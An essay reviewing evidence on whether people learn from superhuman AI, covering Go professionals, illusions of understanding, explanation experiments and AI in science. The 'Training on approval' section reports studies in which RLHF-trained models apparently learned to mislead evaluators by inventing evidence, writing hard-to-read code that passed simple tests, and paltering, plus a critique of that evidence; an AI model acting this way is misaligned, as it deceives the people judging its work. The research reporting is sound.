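Shin and colleagues give good evidence that memorizing the programs' moves doesn't fully explain the professionals' improvement. About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendations also improved. So did play between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had diverged from every earlier game in the database by move 21.

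Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first new move in a game lost about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did, and afterward it lost only about 0.1 more. New moves were still slightly worse than familiar ones, but players lost less by experimenting.

In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind says that AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries. He says it then dropped some of them in favor of its own, which professionals now study.

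### When the improvement came, and who gained

Professional Go players seem to have needed more than AlphaGo's games to improve much. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found that play improved meaningfully only after October 2017. Until then, players could study AlphaGo's moves but couldn't use the program to analyze positions of their own. Open-source programs such as Leela Zero then let them enter any position and see each side's chance of winning and the moves the program would play next.

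Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned more from the programs' reasoning than from their moves. That is plausible, but the open-source programs also let players practice at home and get immediate feedback on each of their ideas. We can't tell from the data whether players improved because of better explanations or more practice with feedback. Players may also have needed 18 months to absorb AlphaGo's games.

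Most professionals seem to have adopted the new programs quickly. An official of the Korea Baduk Association said in a post by Facebook AI (2019) that almost every competitive professional in Korea was using ELF OpenGo, Facebook's own program, to analyze games.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) measured the gain in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* by comparing games from 2015 to 2019, before and after the first such program became public. Before the release, a professional's average move lowered the chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterward, that loss fell by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Players also made fewer serious errors, and the worst mistake in a game became 4 to 7 points smaller. The data end in 2019, so secret use of programs in online matches during the pandemic can't explain the gain.

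Younger players improved more than older ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that the younger players were more open to the programs and better at using them. Younger players also have more years left to benefit from relearning the game, which may also help explain the difference.

The gain was largest early in the game. Choi and colleagues studied 750,990 moves in 25,033 games, exactly 30 moves per game, and Shin and colleagues' 2023 study covers only the first 60 moves of each game. A professional game lasts about 216 moves, so the 30% figure can't describe whole games. Similar positions also recur often in openings, so players have the most chances to practice what they learn there.

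### One rise, then a plateau

Human play at Go seems to have improved once, over a few years, and then mostly leveled off. A news report reposted in Kowatek's *Humans have improved at Go since AIs have become best* gives a yearly index of move quality that stayed between about −0.2 and 0.2 until 2015 and was above 0.7 from 2018 to 2021.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, extend the record to 2026 with a measure of style they call "tension." Tension is high when the fates of many groups of stones depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several parts of the board. In professional games, it peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled well above the level of earlier decades. They note that openings followed a similar pattern, changing fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilizing.

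Tension doesn't measure strength, and random moves produce more of it than professional play. Tension also began to rise around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AI may not be the only cause. There is no comparable measure of move quality after 2021, so players may have improved slowly since then.

Cerioli and colleagues also found a likely reason for a plateau. In balanced positions, human error rates climb steadily through the late middle of the game, as unresolved fights accumulate, while strong programs still rarely err. Players can learn a program's ideas about which positions are good, but not its capacity to search thousands of continuations. If that capacity matters most late in the game, improving everything else yields less and less, as with the fixed share in Amdahl's formula.

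Shin and colleagues and Choi and colleagues each used a single program to grade play from all years, and by that fixed standard professional Go players have caught up somewhat. But the programs have improved too, so the gap to the best ones may not have narrowed. The essayist Karlsson, who is enthusiastic about what Go players have learned from AI, says they aren't keeping up with it. If the programs kept improving after a one-time gain in human play, the gap would eventually be wider than before the gain, as the lag formula implies.

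The evidence from chess is weaker. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) examines players on the website Lichess, who can have a program analyze their games afterward. Reviewing a lost game was associated with more accurate play later. The difference was as large as one would expect from a rating one standard deviation higher, which is surprisingly large for a single review. In a check on 3,000 players' games against other people, the association was statistically clear in only one of two analyses, and the total number of games reviewed made no clear difference. Players also choose whether to review a loss, and those who do may be working harder at chess in other ways.

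The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study had grown up with superhuman programs or trained with them for years, yet they solved only a quarter of the puzzles at first. The researchers had chosen unusually hard positions, where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so the score doesn't measure the gap between grandmasters and AlphaZero in ordinary games. It does suggest that the grandmasters still had much to learn after decades of asking programs about particular moves.

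### What games leave out

The rules of Go don't change, so a corner sequence that a professional learned in 2018 is still useful. A mathematician reading a machine's proof, though, may have to learn definitions that never come up again. The Go professionals also practiced the new ideas in hundreds of games, whereas a mathematician may get only a few chances to use the central idea of a difficult proof.

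Games also have an undisputed score. A Go program can put a number on any move, and players accept it because the program wins. There is no such number for how fruitful a definition is or whether a research question is worth asking. A proof assistant can confirm that a theorem is true, but it doesn't measure how well a reader understands the argument. Even in Go, the score measures how well people play rather than what they understand, since someone can learn that a move is strong without being able to explain why.

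The feedback is also immediate, which may matter a great deal for whether explanations help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 74 studies in which people made decisions with advice from AI, comparing each human–AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. When people saw the AI's explanations but never learned the right answers, the pairs did about 0.31 SD worse. When people got both explanations and answers, the pairs did about 0.3 SD better, though the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

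Only ten of the studies gave people the answers, and none randomized whether they got them, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The studies also measured how people performed with the AI present, not what they could do alone. But Berger and colleagues offer a sensible explanation: people need to see outcomes to learn when an AI's explanations are reliable. A Go player sees them in the next few moves and the final result, but a mathematician who misunderstands one step of the unique games proof may not find out until something built on it fails months later.

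## Experiments on explanations that convince without informing

A step of the unique games proof that wrongly seems clear is more dangerous than one a mathematician finds unclear, because a mathematician who notices the confusion can stop and ask for help. Psychologists have found that people often feel they understand how something works until they have to explain it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

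In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the experiments that gave this effect its name. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the design. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Then they explained four of them in writing, step by step, including the causal links. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

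The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands how something works in more depth than one does. In experiments, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how something works than they had before. They overestimated themselves more on causal mechanisms than on facts such as national capitals, movie plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This makes sense because someone asked for a capital either comes up with a name or doesn't, but someone with a vague idea of how a zipper works can mistake it for knowledge until they have to write out an explanation.

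*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behavior. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, a mathematician who can apply a machine-proved theorem might feel they understand its proof better than they do.

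AI could strengthen people's illusion that they understand. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem especially prone to overestimate how much they understand when someone is explaining things to them. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

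Rozenblit and Keil's procedure is also an easy partial remedy. Readers can close the chat window and write out the explanation themselves. This exposes gaps in their understanding, but it won't reveal that a complete, coherent explanation is wrong.

### The same advice, with and without reasons

Researchers can separate convincing from informing by giving people the same AI advice with and without an explanation. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* describes an experiment of this kind by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues, in which 72 experts and 156 other screeners evaluated 48 proposals for improving health care from a 2024 competition. Some screeners had no AI help, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with its reasons.

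*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reports, from the 2026 version of the paper, that people made better decisions with bare recommendations than they did alone. When the same recommendations came with written reasons, people followed them more but decided no better than they did alone. Okoone, a technology firm that summarized the paper, reports that the problem was mainly persuasive rejections. Screeners who read them turned down more proposals that a panel of four experts would have advanced. Decisions counted as better if they were closer to those of the four experts, who were themselves judging early, untried ideas.

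The Harvard page on the first version of the same experiment calls the explained recommendations "particularly effective" and says people were more likely to follow them, but following advice more often is an improvement only if the advice is right.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in classification tasks. Explanations made people rely on the AI more but didn't make them significantly more accurate than seeing its predictions alone.

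In a study reported by DHInsights, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when they saw explanations with the AI's predictions than when they saw the predictions alone, though they weren't significantly more accurate. This is useful because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can order another test. But the physicians could compare the explanations with their medical training, which a patient reading the same text doesn't have.

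### Explanations of electricity forecasts

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on a wider range of tasks, but all 2,730 judgments came from AI models rather than people. A program predicted one French household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explained the forecasts using a method that had earned them average quality scores of 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 in an earlier study. The same two models then served as judges in five experiments, with tasks such as guessing how far off a forecast was or how it would change if the inputs changed.

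The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. One experiment included a placebo, an explanation written for a different week.

| What the judge saw | Correct guesses about the size of the error | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 45% | 3.81 |
| Data and the right explanation | 48% | 3.95 |
| Data and another week's explanation | 46% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of what it said. But the rise was small, and an earlier experiment that also compared data alone with data plus the right explanation found no significant difference in confidence. The lack of a clear benefit is the more consistent result.

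The explanations clearly did harm in the last experiment. The researchers corrupted the record of past consumption, which made the forecasts unreliable, and had the models explain these forecasts too. The models described the false figures as sensible. Judges with explanations flagged 15% of the unreliable forecasts, compared with 30% for judges without them. On normal weeks, explanations raised the share of forecasts that judges correctly accepted from 95% to 98%. So the explanations seem to have made judges more willing to accept any forecast.

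### What people can find in a machine's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers might hope to learn more from this text than from an explanation written afterward. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones.

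Researchers took the reasoning that two models had written for grade-school math problems, deleted one sentence, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version differed in meaning, the original sentence had depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. In each question, a target sentence and four earlier ones were marked, and participants chose which of the four would change the target if removed.

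People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and people who spent longer on a question did no better.

In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because deleting it changes how the model starts its next sentence. The earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 meters, is an obvious choice, but deleting it makes no such difference, probably because the model can still read the length in the problem itself.

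Someone who picks the restatement knows which fact supports the target sentence but is wrong about what led the model to write it. The study is good evidence that people can't infer a model's process from its text, but weak evidence that they misunderstand the argument. Readers of a proof need to understand the argument. The process matters more when someone wants to predict what a system will do in a new situation. People also scored higher on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (38%) than on Qwen-3's (21%, which is worse than guessing).

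In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had fifty people search for errors in GPT-5's solution to a problem, presented in six formats. Some versions were correct, and others contained one planted error. People located the faulty step 95.5% of the time in a plain step-by-step solution, but only 57% of the time in a version that first set out a plan and then carried it out. They also reported errors in 19% of the correct planned versions, compared with 8% of the correct plain ones.

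The planned format was nevertheless the most popular. Lim and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between what people prefer and what helps them, but the planned format beat the plain one by only 13 votes to 11. People also rated the plain format easiest to understand. The gap in finding errors is much larger, though with 50 participants each percentage is based on a few dozen judgments at most. That gap suggests that adding visible structure to an explanation can make its mistakes harder to find.

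### Training on approval

If people can't reliably spot errors, training a model to please them could teach it to hide errors. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model toward outputs with high predicted ratings.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affected people's judgment of a model's answers. The model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators, who had the story and three minutes per question, decided whether each answer was right. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but evaluators approved its answers more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% when the model was trained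 on one set of predicted ratings, and from 47% to 70% when it was trained on another.

In a separate test, ten students evaluated computer programs, and the rise was 18 points. The trained models had learned to invent evidence from the stories and to write hard-to-read programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

However, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The code also left the stories out of the input to the model that predicted ratings. When the critics restored the text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They corrected only one of the three training setups and didn't repeat the tests with people.

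Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The broken setup is still informative because it resembles people rating explanations of a proof they can't follow. Neither the model nor its grader could identify the right answer, but the grader could still reward arguments that sounded good. Even then the harm isn't inevitable, because when the critics used the newer model without restoring the missing text, training no longer raised predicted ratings at the expense of accuracy, though the model did little better than guessing.

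*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar conflict in a different setup. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top rating, an increase of 48%. On one benchmark, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked, including empty rhetoric and paltering (using true statements to mislead). These results don't show whether people believed what the model wrote.

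### How people decide whom to trust

An AI answer can affect people's judgment even without a persuasive explanation. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong, and could always decline to answer. Access to AI cut "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, according to *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026).

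The drop in accuracy is weak evidence about AI in general, because the researchers had picked questions that the AI got wrong. It is more worrying that people almost stopped saying "I don't know", since they can't tell in advance which questions the AI will get wrong. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing mistakes restored only some of their caution. Another of Constantin's reports, *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (2026), describes a study in which people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time.

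Learning the right answers helps people adjust how much they rely on an AI, as Berger and colleagues suspected from comparing earlier studies. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* People discussed five reasoning questions in a row with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong, or right half the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, but this difference wasn't reliable.

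The feedback doesn't seem to have made people better at judging arguments. A source's good record raised their trust in a bare hint, such as "the correct answer is A", about as much as it raised their trust in a full conversation, so they had apparently learned that the source was reliable. True arguments were more persuasive than false ones only when people had been very confident of their own answer beforehand.

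### Omitted details, idealizations and false reasons

Even an honest explainer has to simplify. Heck (2026) points out in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because a full account would have to include every cause and condition. An explanation that only leaves out detail can still be true in everything it states.

An idealization is a false statement that is close enough to the truth for its purpose. For example, assuming no air resistance works for a falling stone but not for a feather. An explanation can also give the wrong reason for a result by naming something the result doesn't depend on. A simplification that readers can't verify may do either, and they can't compare it with the full reasoning to find out which.

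Suppose an AI system uses 10,000 readings to decide when to open the gates of a dam. It tells the operators, "The gates open when heavy rain or snow is forecast." In the past year the gates opened on 30 days, all of them working days with rainstorms, when a lot of water was on its way to the reservoir and electricity was expensive. On every other day, no storm was forecast, little water was coming, and electricity was cheap.

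| What the system relies on | What its explanation does | Rainstorm, working day | Heavy snow, working day | Rainstorm, holiday with cheap electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast rain and snow, plus small adjustments for timing | Leaves out detail | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| Water expected to reach the reservoir soon | Idealizes, since snow doesn't run off until it melts | Opens | Stays closed | Opens |
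| Price of electricity | Misstates the reason | Opens | Opens | Stays closed |

An operator who checks the explanation against the past year will find that it fits every day, whichever row is true. The differences matter because a system that follows the price of electricity could let the reservoir overflow on a holiday.

Heavy snow or a storm on a holiday would settle the question, but the operator doesn't have the table that makes these tests look obvious. To pick out electricity prices from 10,000 readings as worth testing, the operator would need to know something about how the system works. Someone who could learn that from the full reasoning wouldn't need the simplification. Asking the system for a longer explanation might help, but the operator would have to trust that explanation too.

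Auditors who can't see inside a commercial AI system sometimes build a simpler program that imitates its outputs, then explain that program instead. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) warns that the imitation can match the original's predictions exactly but work differently, and so have a different explanation. Its example is an imitation program from an audit by the news organization The Markup. Standard methods identify whether a product's brand is Amazon as the most important factor in that program, but it may not be the most important factor in the original system.

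### Checks that don't require following the reasoning

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help people make decisions only when they let people verify the AI's answer. Lim and colleagues build on this and add, from other work, that people verify only when it takes little effort.

For example, an AI system might report that 8,633 is not a prime number and explain that it equals 89 × 97. Finding those factors by hand could take a while, but anyone who can multiply can confirm them in a minute, even if the system's method for finding them is too advanced to follow. Fok and Weld's condition can therefore hold for subjects too advanced for the reader, provided the answer comes with something the reader can check. Many answers, such as a long-term economic plan, come with no such check. Even when the reader can confirm that an answer is right, they may still not know how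 to factor another number.

Testing predictions works for a wider range of subjects. If the dam's operators have a simulator, they can take a day when the gates opened, replace half of the readings with those from a dry day, and see whether the gates still open. If a single reading is responsible, they can find it among the 10,000 by repeated halving in at most 14 tests, without understanding how the system uses it. They need many more tests if the system responds only to combinations of readings. Outside a simulator, they may have to wait years for the right kind of day, and they might learn the result from a flood. Some claims, such as that a new mathematical definition will prove fruitful, may take decades to test.

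If a claim is written formally, software such as Lean can check it. Lean checks a proof just as reliably when no person can follow it, so this is the strongest of the checks for mathematics. In an explanation, as with Astra's summary, Lean can check only the precise claims. It could confirm from one counterexample that a theorem is false without assumption X, but that wouldn't prove that X is the main idea, since a proof may need a dozen assumptions. The reader also has to understand the formal claim. In the worked examples in Explorable Proofs, Lean computes numbers that a student already knows how to read, but a reader who lacks the concepts in a claim would understand no more of it than the clerk with the rulebook.

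The remaining suggestion is to have a second AI system criticize the explanation. The electricity study gives reason for caution, and it is more direct evidence about AI reviewers than about people because its judges were AI models. Reading an explanation halved the share of unreliable forecasts they caught. They were older models, and nobody had told them to look for flaws in the explanation, so a dedicated critic might do much better. But a critic that reads only the explanation has the same problem as the dam's operators. The critic needs access to the system or the full proof, and it shouldn't share the first system's blind spots.

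Readers also need a way to judge the criticism. According to Okoone, the team that ran the proposal experiment suggests showing people reasons both for and against, but hasn't yet tested this. Jones and colleagues found that true arguments weren't generally more persuasive, which suggests that people would often side with whichever system argued better. A critic is more useful when it points to something the reader can check, such as a single step that doesn't follow or a holiday storm when the gates stayed closed. The reader can then reject a bad explanation of a system they could never have analyzed themselves. If the critic finds nothing, the reader learns much less, because the explanation may have a flaw that the critic couldn't find either.

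## Scientific cases of accurate prediction and human understanding

Scientists can often check an AI system's answers against observations, even when they can't follow how the system reached them. If a program keeps predicting protein shapes correctly, biologists have good reason to rely on it. But its accuracy doesn't show whether they understand proteins better. Finding that out requires a test of understanding that suits working scientists.

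### Seeing a result coming

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed such a test, and *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) uses it to judge what AI has contributed to science. By this test, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognize the theory's characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder.

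The criterion depends on who is using the theory, since an expert may see consequences that a student has to calculate. An examiner can apply it by asking for predictions about new situations, much as in a transfer test. But people can see the consequences of a false theory as clearly as those of a true one, so the examiner also has to check that the predictions are correct.

Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. If it explained nothing, scientists would still use it constantly, but its answers alone wouldn't meet de Regt's criterion. A chemist who learned a reaction's products at one temperature would have to consult the oracle again to learn them at another. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, ask what would happen if people lost access to a similar oracle.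 They would still have the vaccine it had provided, but nobody could explain why the vaccine worked or continue the research.

However, scientists already have such an oracle in nature, as David Deutsch pointed out long before current AI systems existed. Any experiment that people can carry out gives the correct result without an explanation. People worked out chemistry from such results. An AI oracle could therefore help them understand more by supplying in seconds an answer that would take months to get in a laboratory. They would still have to choose revealing questions and find the pattern in the answers. If those steps take most of the time, Amdahl's law limits how much a faster oracle can help.

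### A microscope, a muse and a teacher

Krenn and colleagues describe three roles that AI and other advanced computing can play in scientific understanding. One is a "computational microscope" that shows people what they can't observe directly. Simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein, for example, revealed biological functions that differ between its open and closed forms and changed how biologists think about the sugars on its surface.

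A program can serve as a source of inspiration by producing a surprising result that people then explain. Chemists expected ammonia under high pressure to form a dense solid of ordinary ammonia molecules, each with one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms. But a computer search found a stable arrangement in which layers with two hydrogens per nitrogen alternate with layers with four. The chemists recognized a familiar process from acid chemistry, in which one molecule passes a hydrogen nucleus to another. They can now apply the idea to other materials under pressure without running a simulation.

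In the remaining role, the machine itself understands and can teach. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues found no example of this in the literature or from the dozens of scientists they surveyed. They propose two conditions, either of which would show that a machine understands. The machine could recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context, or it could transfer its understanding to a human expert. The second condition is close to Michie's idea of an ultra-strong learner.

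They turn it into a test in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions both separately. The teacher passes if the referee can't tell their explanations apart in quality across various contexts.

This test would be easier to run on today's conversational systems than on the programs of 2022. But Krenn and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the explanation is true. A fluent teacher could pass with a false theory if the student learned it well and the referee didn't know it was false. If only the machine has mastered the subject, the referee would need to compare the student's predictions with experiments.

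### Protein shapes without protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, the AlphaFold database offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Finding a protein's shape used to require long and uncertain laboratory work, but a biologist can now look up the likely shape even if nobody has measured it.

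Calling this a solution to the protein folding problem, as people often do, conflates two things that *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes. A protein's structure is the stable shape in which its chain ends up, and folding is the physical process that takes it there. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (2026) calls it a paradox that researchers can often predict one or a few of a protein's working shapes, but not its full range of shapes, the path and speed of its folding, how it switches between shapes, or how prone it is to misfold. This gap could matter for medicine, since folding may play a part in diseases that destroy nerve cells.

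By de Regt's criterion, a biologist who understood protein folding could often predict roughly, without a computer, how swapping one amino acid for another would change a protein's shape. AlphaFold's predictions don't give biologists that ability, which is why Krenn and colleagues call the program an oracle.

The same predictions can still work like a microscope, by showing biologists structures they can reason about. A biologist who sees a deep pocket in a predicted structure can reason that a small molecule might fit there and block the protein, and can see without calculating anything that a larger molecule probably wouldn't fit. AlphaFold has therefore probably helped people understand what particular proteins do much more than it has helped them understand why chains fold as they do.

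### Evidence from outside the model

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people can use a model to understand a phenomenon even if they can't see how the model works. She starts with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves whenever more than 70% of its neighbors are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin stays where it is when only 30% of its neighbors are of its own kind.

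The model shows how a city could become segregated without institutional racism. Understanding this doesn't require knowing whether a person or a computer moved the coins, or in what order. But to explain an actual city, researchers need evidence that such preferences drive people's moves. Sullivan calls a lack of this evidence link uncertainty, and argues that it limits understanding more than opacity does.

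She compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on one form of diabetes, perhaps because it relied partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, and doctors test for diabetes at routine checkups. Researchers can use it to form hypotheses about causes, but not to confirm them.

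The last network predicted sexual orientation from photographs. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it correctly identified which was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating-site photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones, so its accuracy does not help explain the origins of sexual orientation.

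Critics reply that Schelling's model is a poor comparison because he chose its rules, and they are simple enough for people to reason with. If the rule required 60% of a coin's neighbors to match it instead of 30%, anyone could see that more coins would move. Nobody chose the rules that a neural network learns, and usually nobody can state them. Outside evidence may show that a network's predictions are reliable without showing why. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) treats these networks as phenomenological models, which capture the pattern in a phenomenon rather than the mechanism behind it.

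Sullivan seems right that opacity alone doesn't rule out understanding, and the face-recognition case shows that accuracy is weak evidence of understanding. But in the skin cancer case, most of the understanding comes from what dermatologists already knew. A transfer test could measure what the network adds. Dermatologists who had used it for a year would judge new moles without it, and researchers would compare their judgments with those of colleagues who had never used it.

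Her point about asking the right question also applies to AlphaFold. Laboratory measurements firmly support its predictions of proteins' final shapes, but they don't show that its calculation follows the steps by which a real chain folds. The model can therefore be excellent evidence about a protein's structure but poor evidence about how it folds.

### Experiments that people learned to read

Physicists have got further in understanding some machine-designed experiments on entangled photons, which are particles of light in a shared quantum state that can't be described one photon at a time. Mario Krenn, who led the 2022 paper, wrote a program called Melvin that searches for arrangements of laboratory equipment. Melvin found a design that produced far more entanglement than expected. Krenn and his colleagues worked out that this happened because the design overlapped the photons' paths so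 that nothing could reveal which crystal had produced them.

The physicists turned this idea into a way of drawing experiments. Each dot is a detector, and each line is a crystal that can send one photon to each of the two detectors it joins. Suppose detectors A, B, C and D form a square, with a crystal along each side, and the physicist wants every detector to receive one photon. That can happen only if the AB and CD crystals each emit a pair of photons, or if the BC and DA crystals do. The four photons are entangled if one pair of crystals emits horizontally polarized light, the other pair emits vertically polarized light, and nothing else distinguishes the two cases.

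Anyone who knows the rules can now see, for example, that adding a crystal between A and C creates no new way for all four detectors to fire unless there is also a crystal between B and D. Before, a physicist would have needed to calculate the outcome or let the program search. Being able to see this without calculation or search meets de Regt's criterion almost exactly.

Krenn and colleagues describe a later program that used the drawings to represent its designs. It solved an open problem about producing quantum states useful for computing, and the solution contained a new interference effect that physicists could understand and apply elsewhere. An idea led to a notation, which led to another idea. A growth-rate gain requires this kind of compounding, but this example has only two steps and comes from one line of research.

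Reports like this also come from people who looked for successes. Krenn and colleagues asked scientists how computers had helped them reach new understanding, so they probably didn't hear about designs that worked but that nobody could explain. They do say that a record-breaking battery material would fail to bring understanding if chemists couldn't use its principle elsewhere. They also set aside programs that rediscover known laws, because the programmers knew what they were looking for and may have built hints into the program.

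The ideas that people extracted may have been fairly easy. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025), one physicist recalls feeling that people could have come up with the idea themselves. "But we didn't," he adds. If he is right, the program's advantage was in searching, and people could easily understand the result once it was found. Krenn has since extended the approach to other areas of physics, where he hopes to find new designs for microscopes and gravitational-wave detectors. How much people learn from these designs may depend on whether someone can invent a notation as readable as the dots and lines.

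### Recomputing the heart of a proof

Physicists face a related difficulty with long proofs. In 1958 the physicist Philip Anderson asked whether disorder can stop interacting quantum particles from spreading heat and settling to a common temperature. The mathematical physicist John Imbrie published a proof in 2016 that it can in a chain of particles, conditional on one assumption. When numerical work challenged this idea in 2019, few physicists knew Imbrie's methods well enough to judge the proof. He tried to explain it to a group of them in Florence, but they were too unfamiliar with his techniques to be convinced.

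Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026), in *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, tried another approach on a more limited proof by Wojciech De Roeck and colleagues. The proof is about a chain of quantum spins, which behave like tiny magnets pointing up or down. It shows that stretches of the chain that block heat are rare, but that a very long chain contains enough of them to prevent normal heat conduction.

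Each spin has a random energy, and a weak disturbance of strength t can flip it. The proof removes the flips step by step, dividing the strength of each flip by the energy change it causes. If that change is almost zero, the result is huge and the step fails. Physicists call this a resonance. A stretch of spins blocks heat if no resonance occurs in it at any step.

Scardicchio and Sondhi computed how often this happens in random chains of up to 32 spins. The chance that a chain of L spins survives step k, having survived the earlier ones, is roughly

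e^(−aₖ · L)

where aₖ is the failure rate per spin at that step. The argument needs the rates a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … to add up to a finite number. With weak disturbances, they do shrink quickly from one step to the next. The chains also survived far more often than the proof guarantees, by six to seven orders of magnitude where a comparison was possible.

The calculation lets physicists foresee the effects of changing t without repeating the computation, whereas the original theorem gave only a very cautious lower bound. The rate at the first step is 1.5t, so about 38% of 32-spin chains survive that step when t = 0.02, and about 15% survive it when t is doubled. The rate at the second step grows roughly as t², so doubling t makes it about four times as large. The results also raised a new question, because the rates seem to stop shrinking near t = 0.08, which suggests an abrupt change in the chain's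 behavior.

Scardicchio and Sondhi tested a proof written by people, but they propose the same strategy for proofs written by machines. Even if Lean has certified a proof, physicists would check that its formal statement matches the physical claim, then isolate manageable parts and recompute or rederive them by familiar methods. AI could help, as Claude helped Scardicchio and Sondhi with their code. While they were finishing their paper, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

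The division of labor makes sense because a proof assistant can rule out errors that a person would miss by recomputing only one part of a proof. People are then free to choose the parts that will teach them most, though choosing well is hard. De Roeck and a coauthor spent most of a week in August 2024 explaining their ideas at a meeting in Oxford, and the paper appeared two years later. For a machine-written proof, an AI system would have to do that explaining.

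### More results and a narrower focus

While these cases are about particular discoveries, Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn about whole fields in which "we produce more but understand less". They think scientists with an accurate predictive model may believe they understand a phenomenon when they don't. In one experiment they cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, with no basis for doing so.

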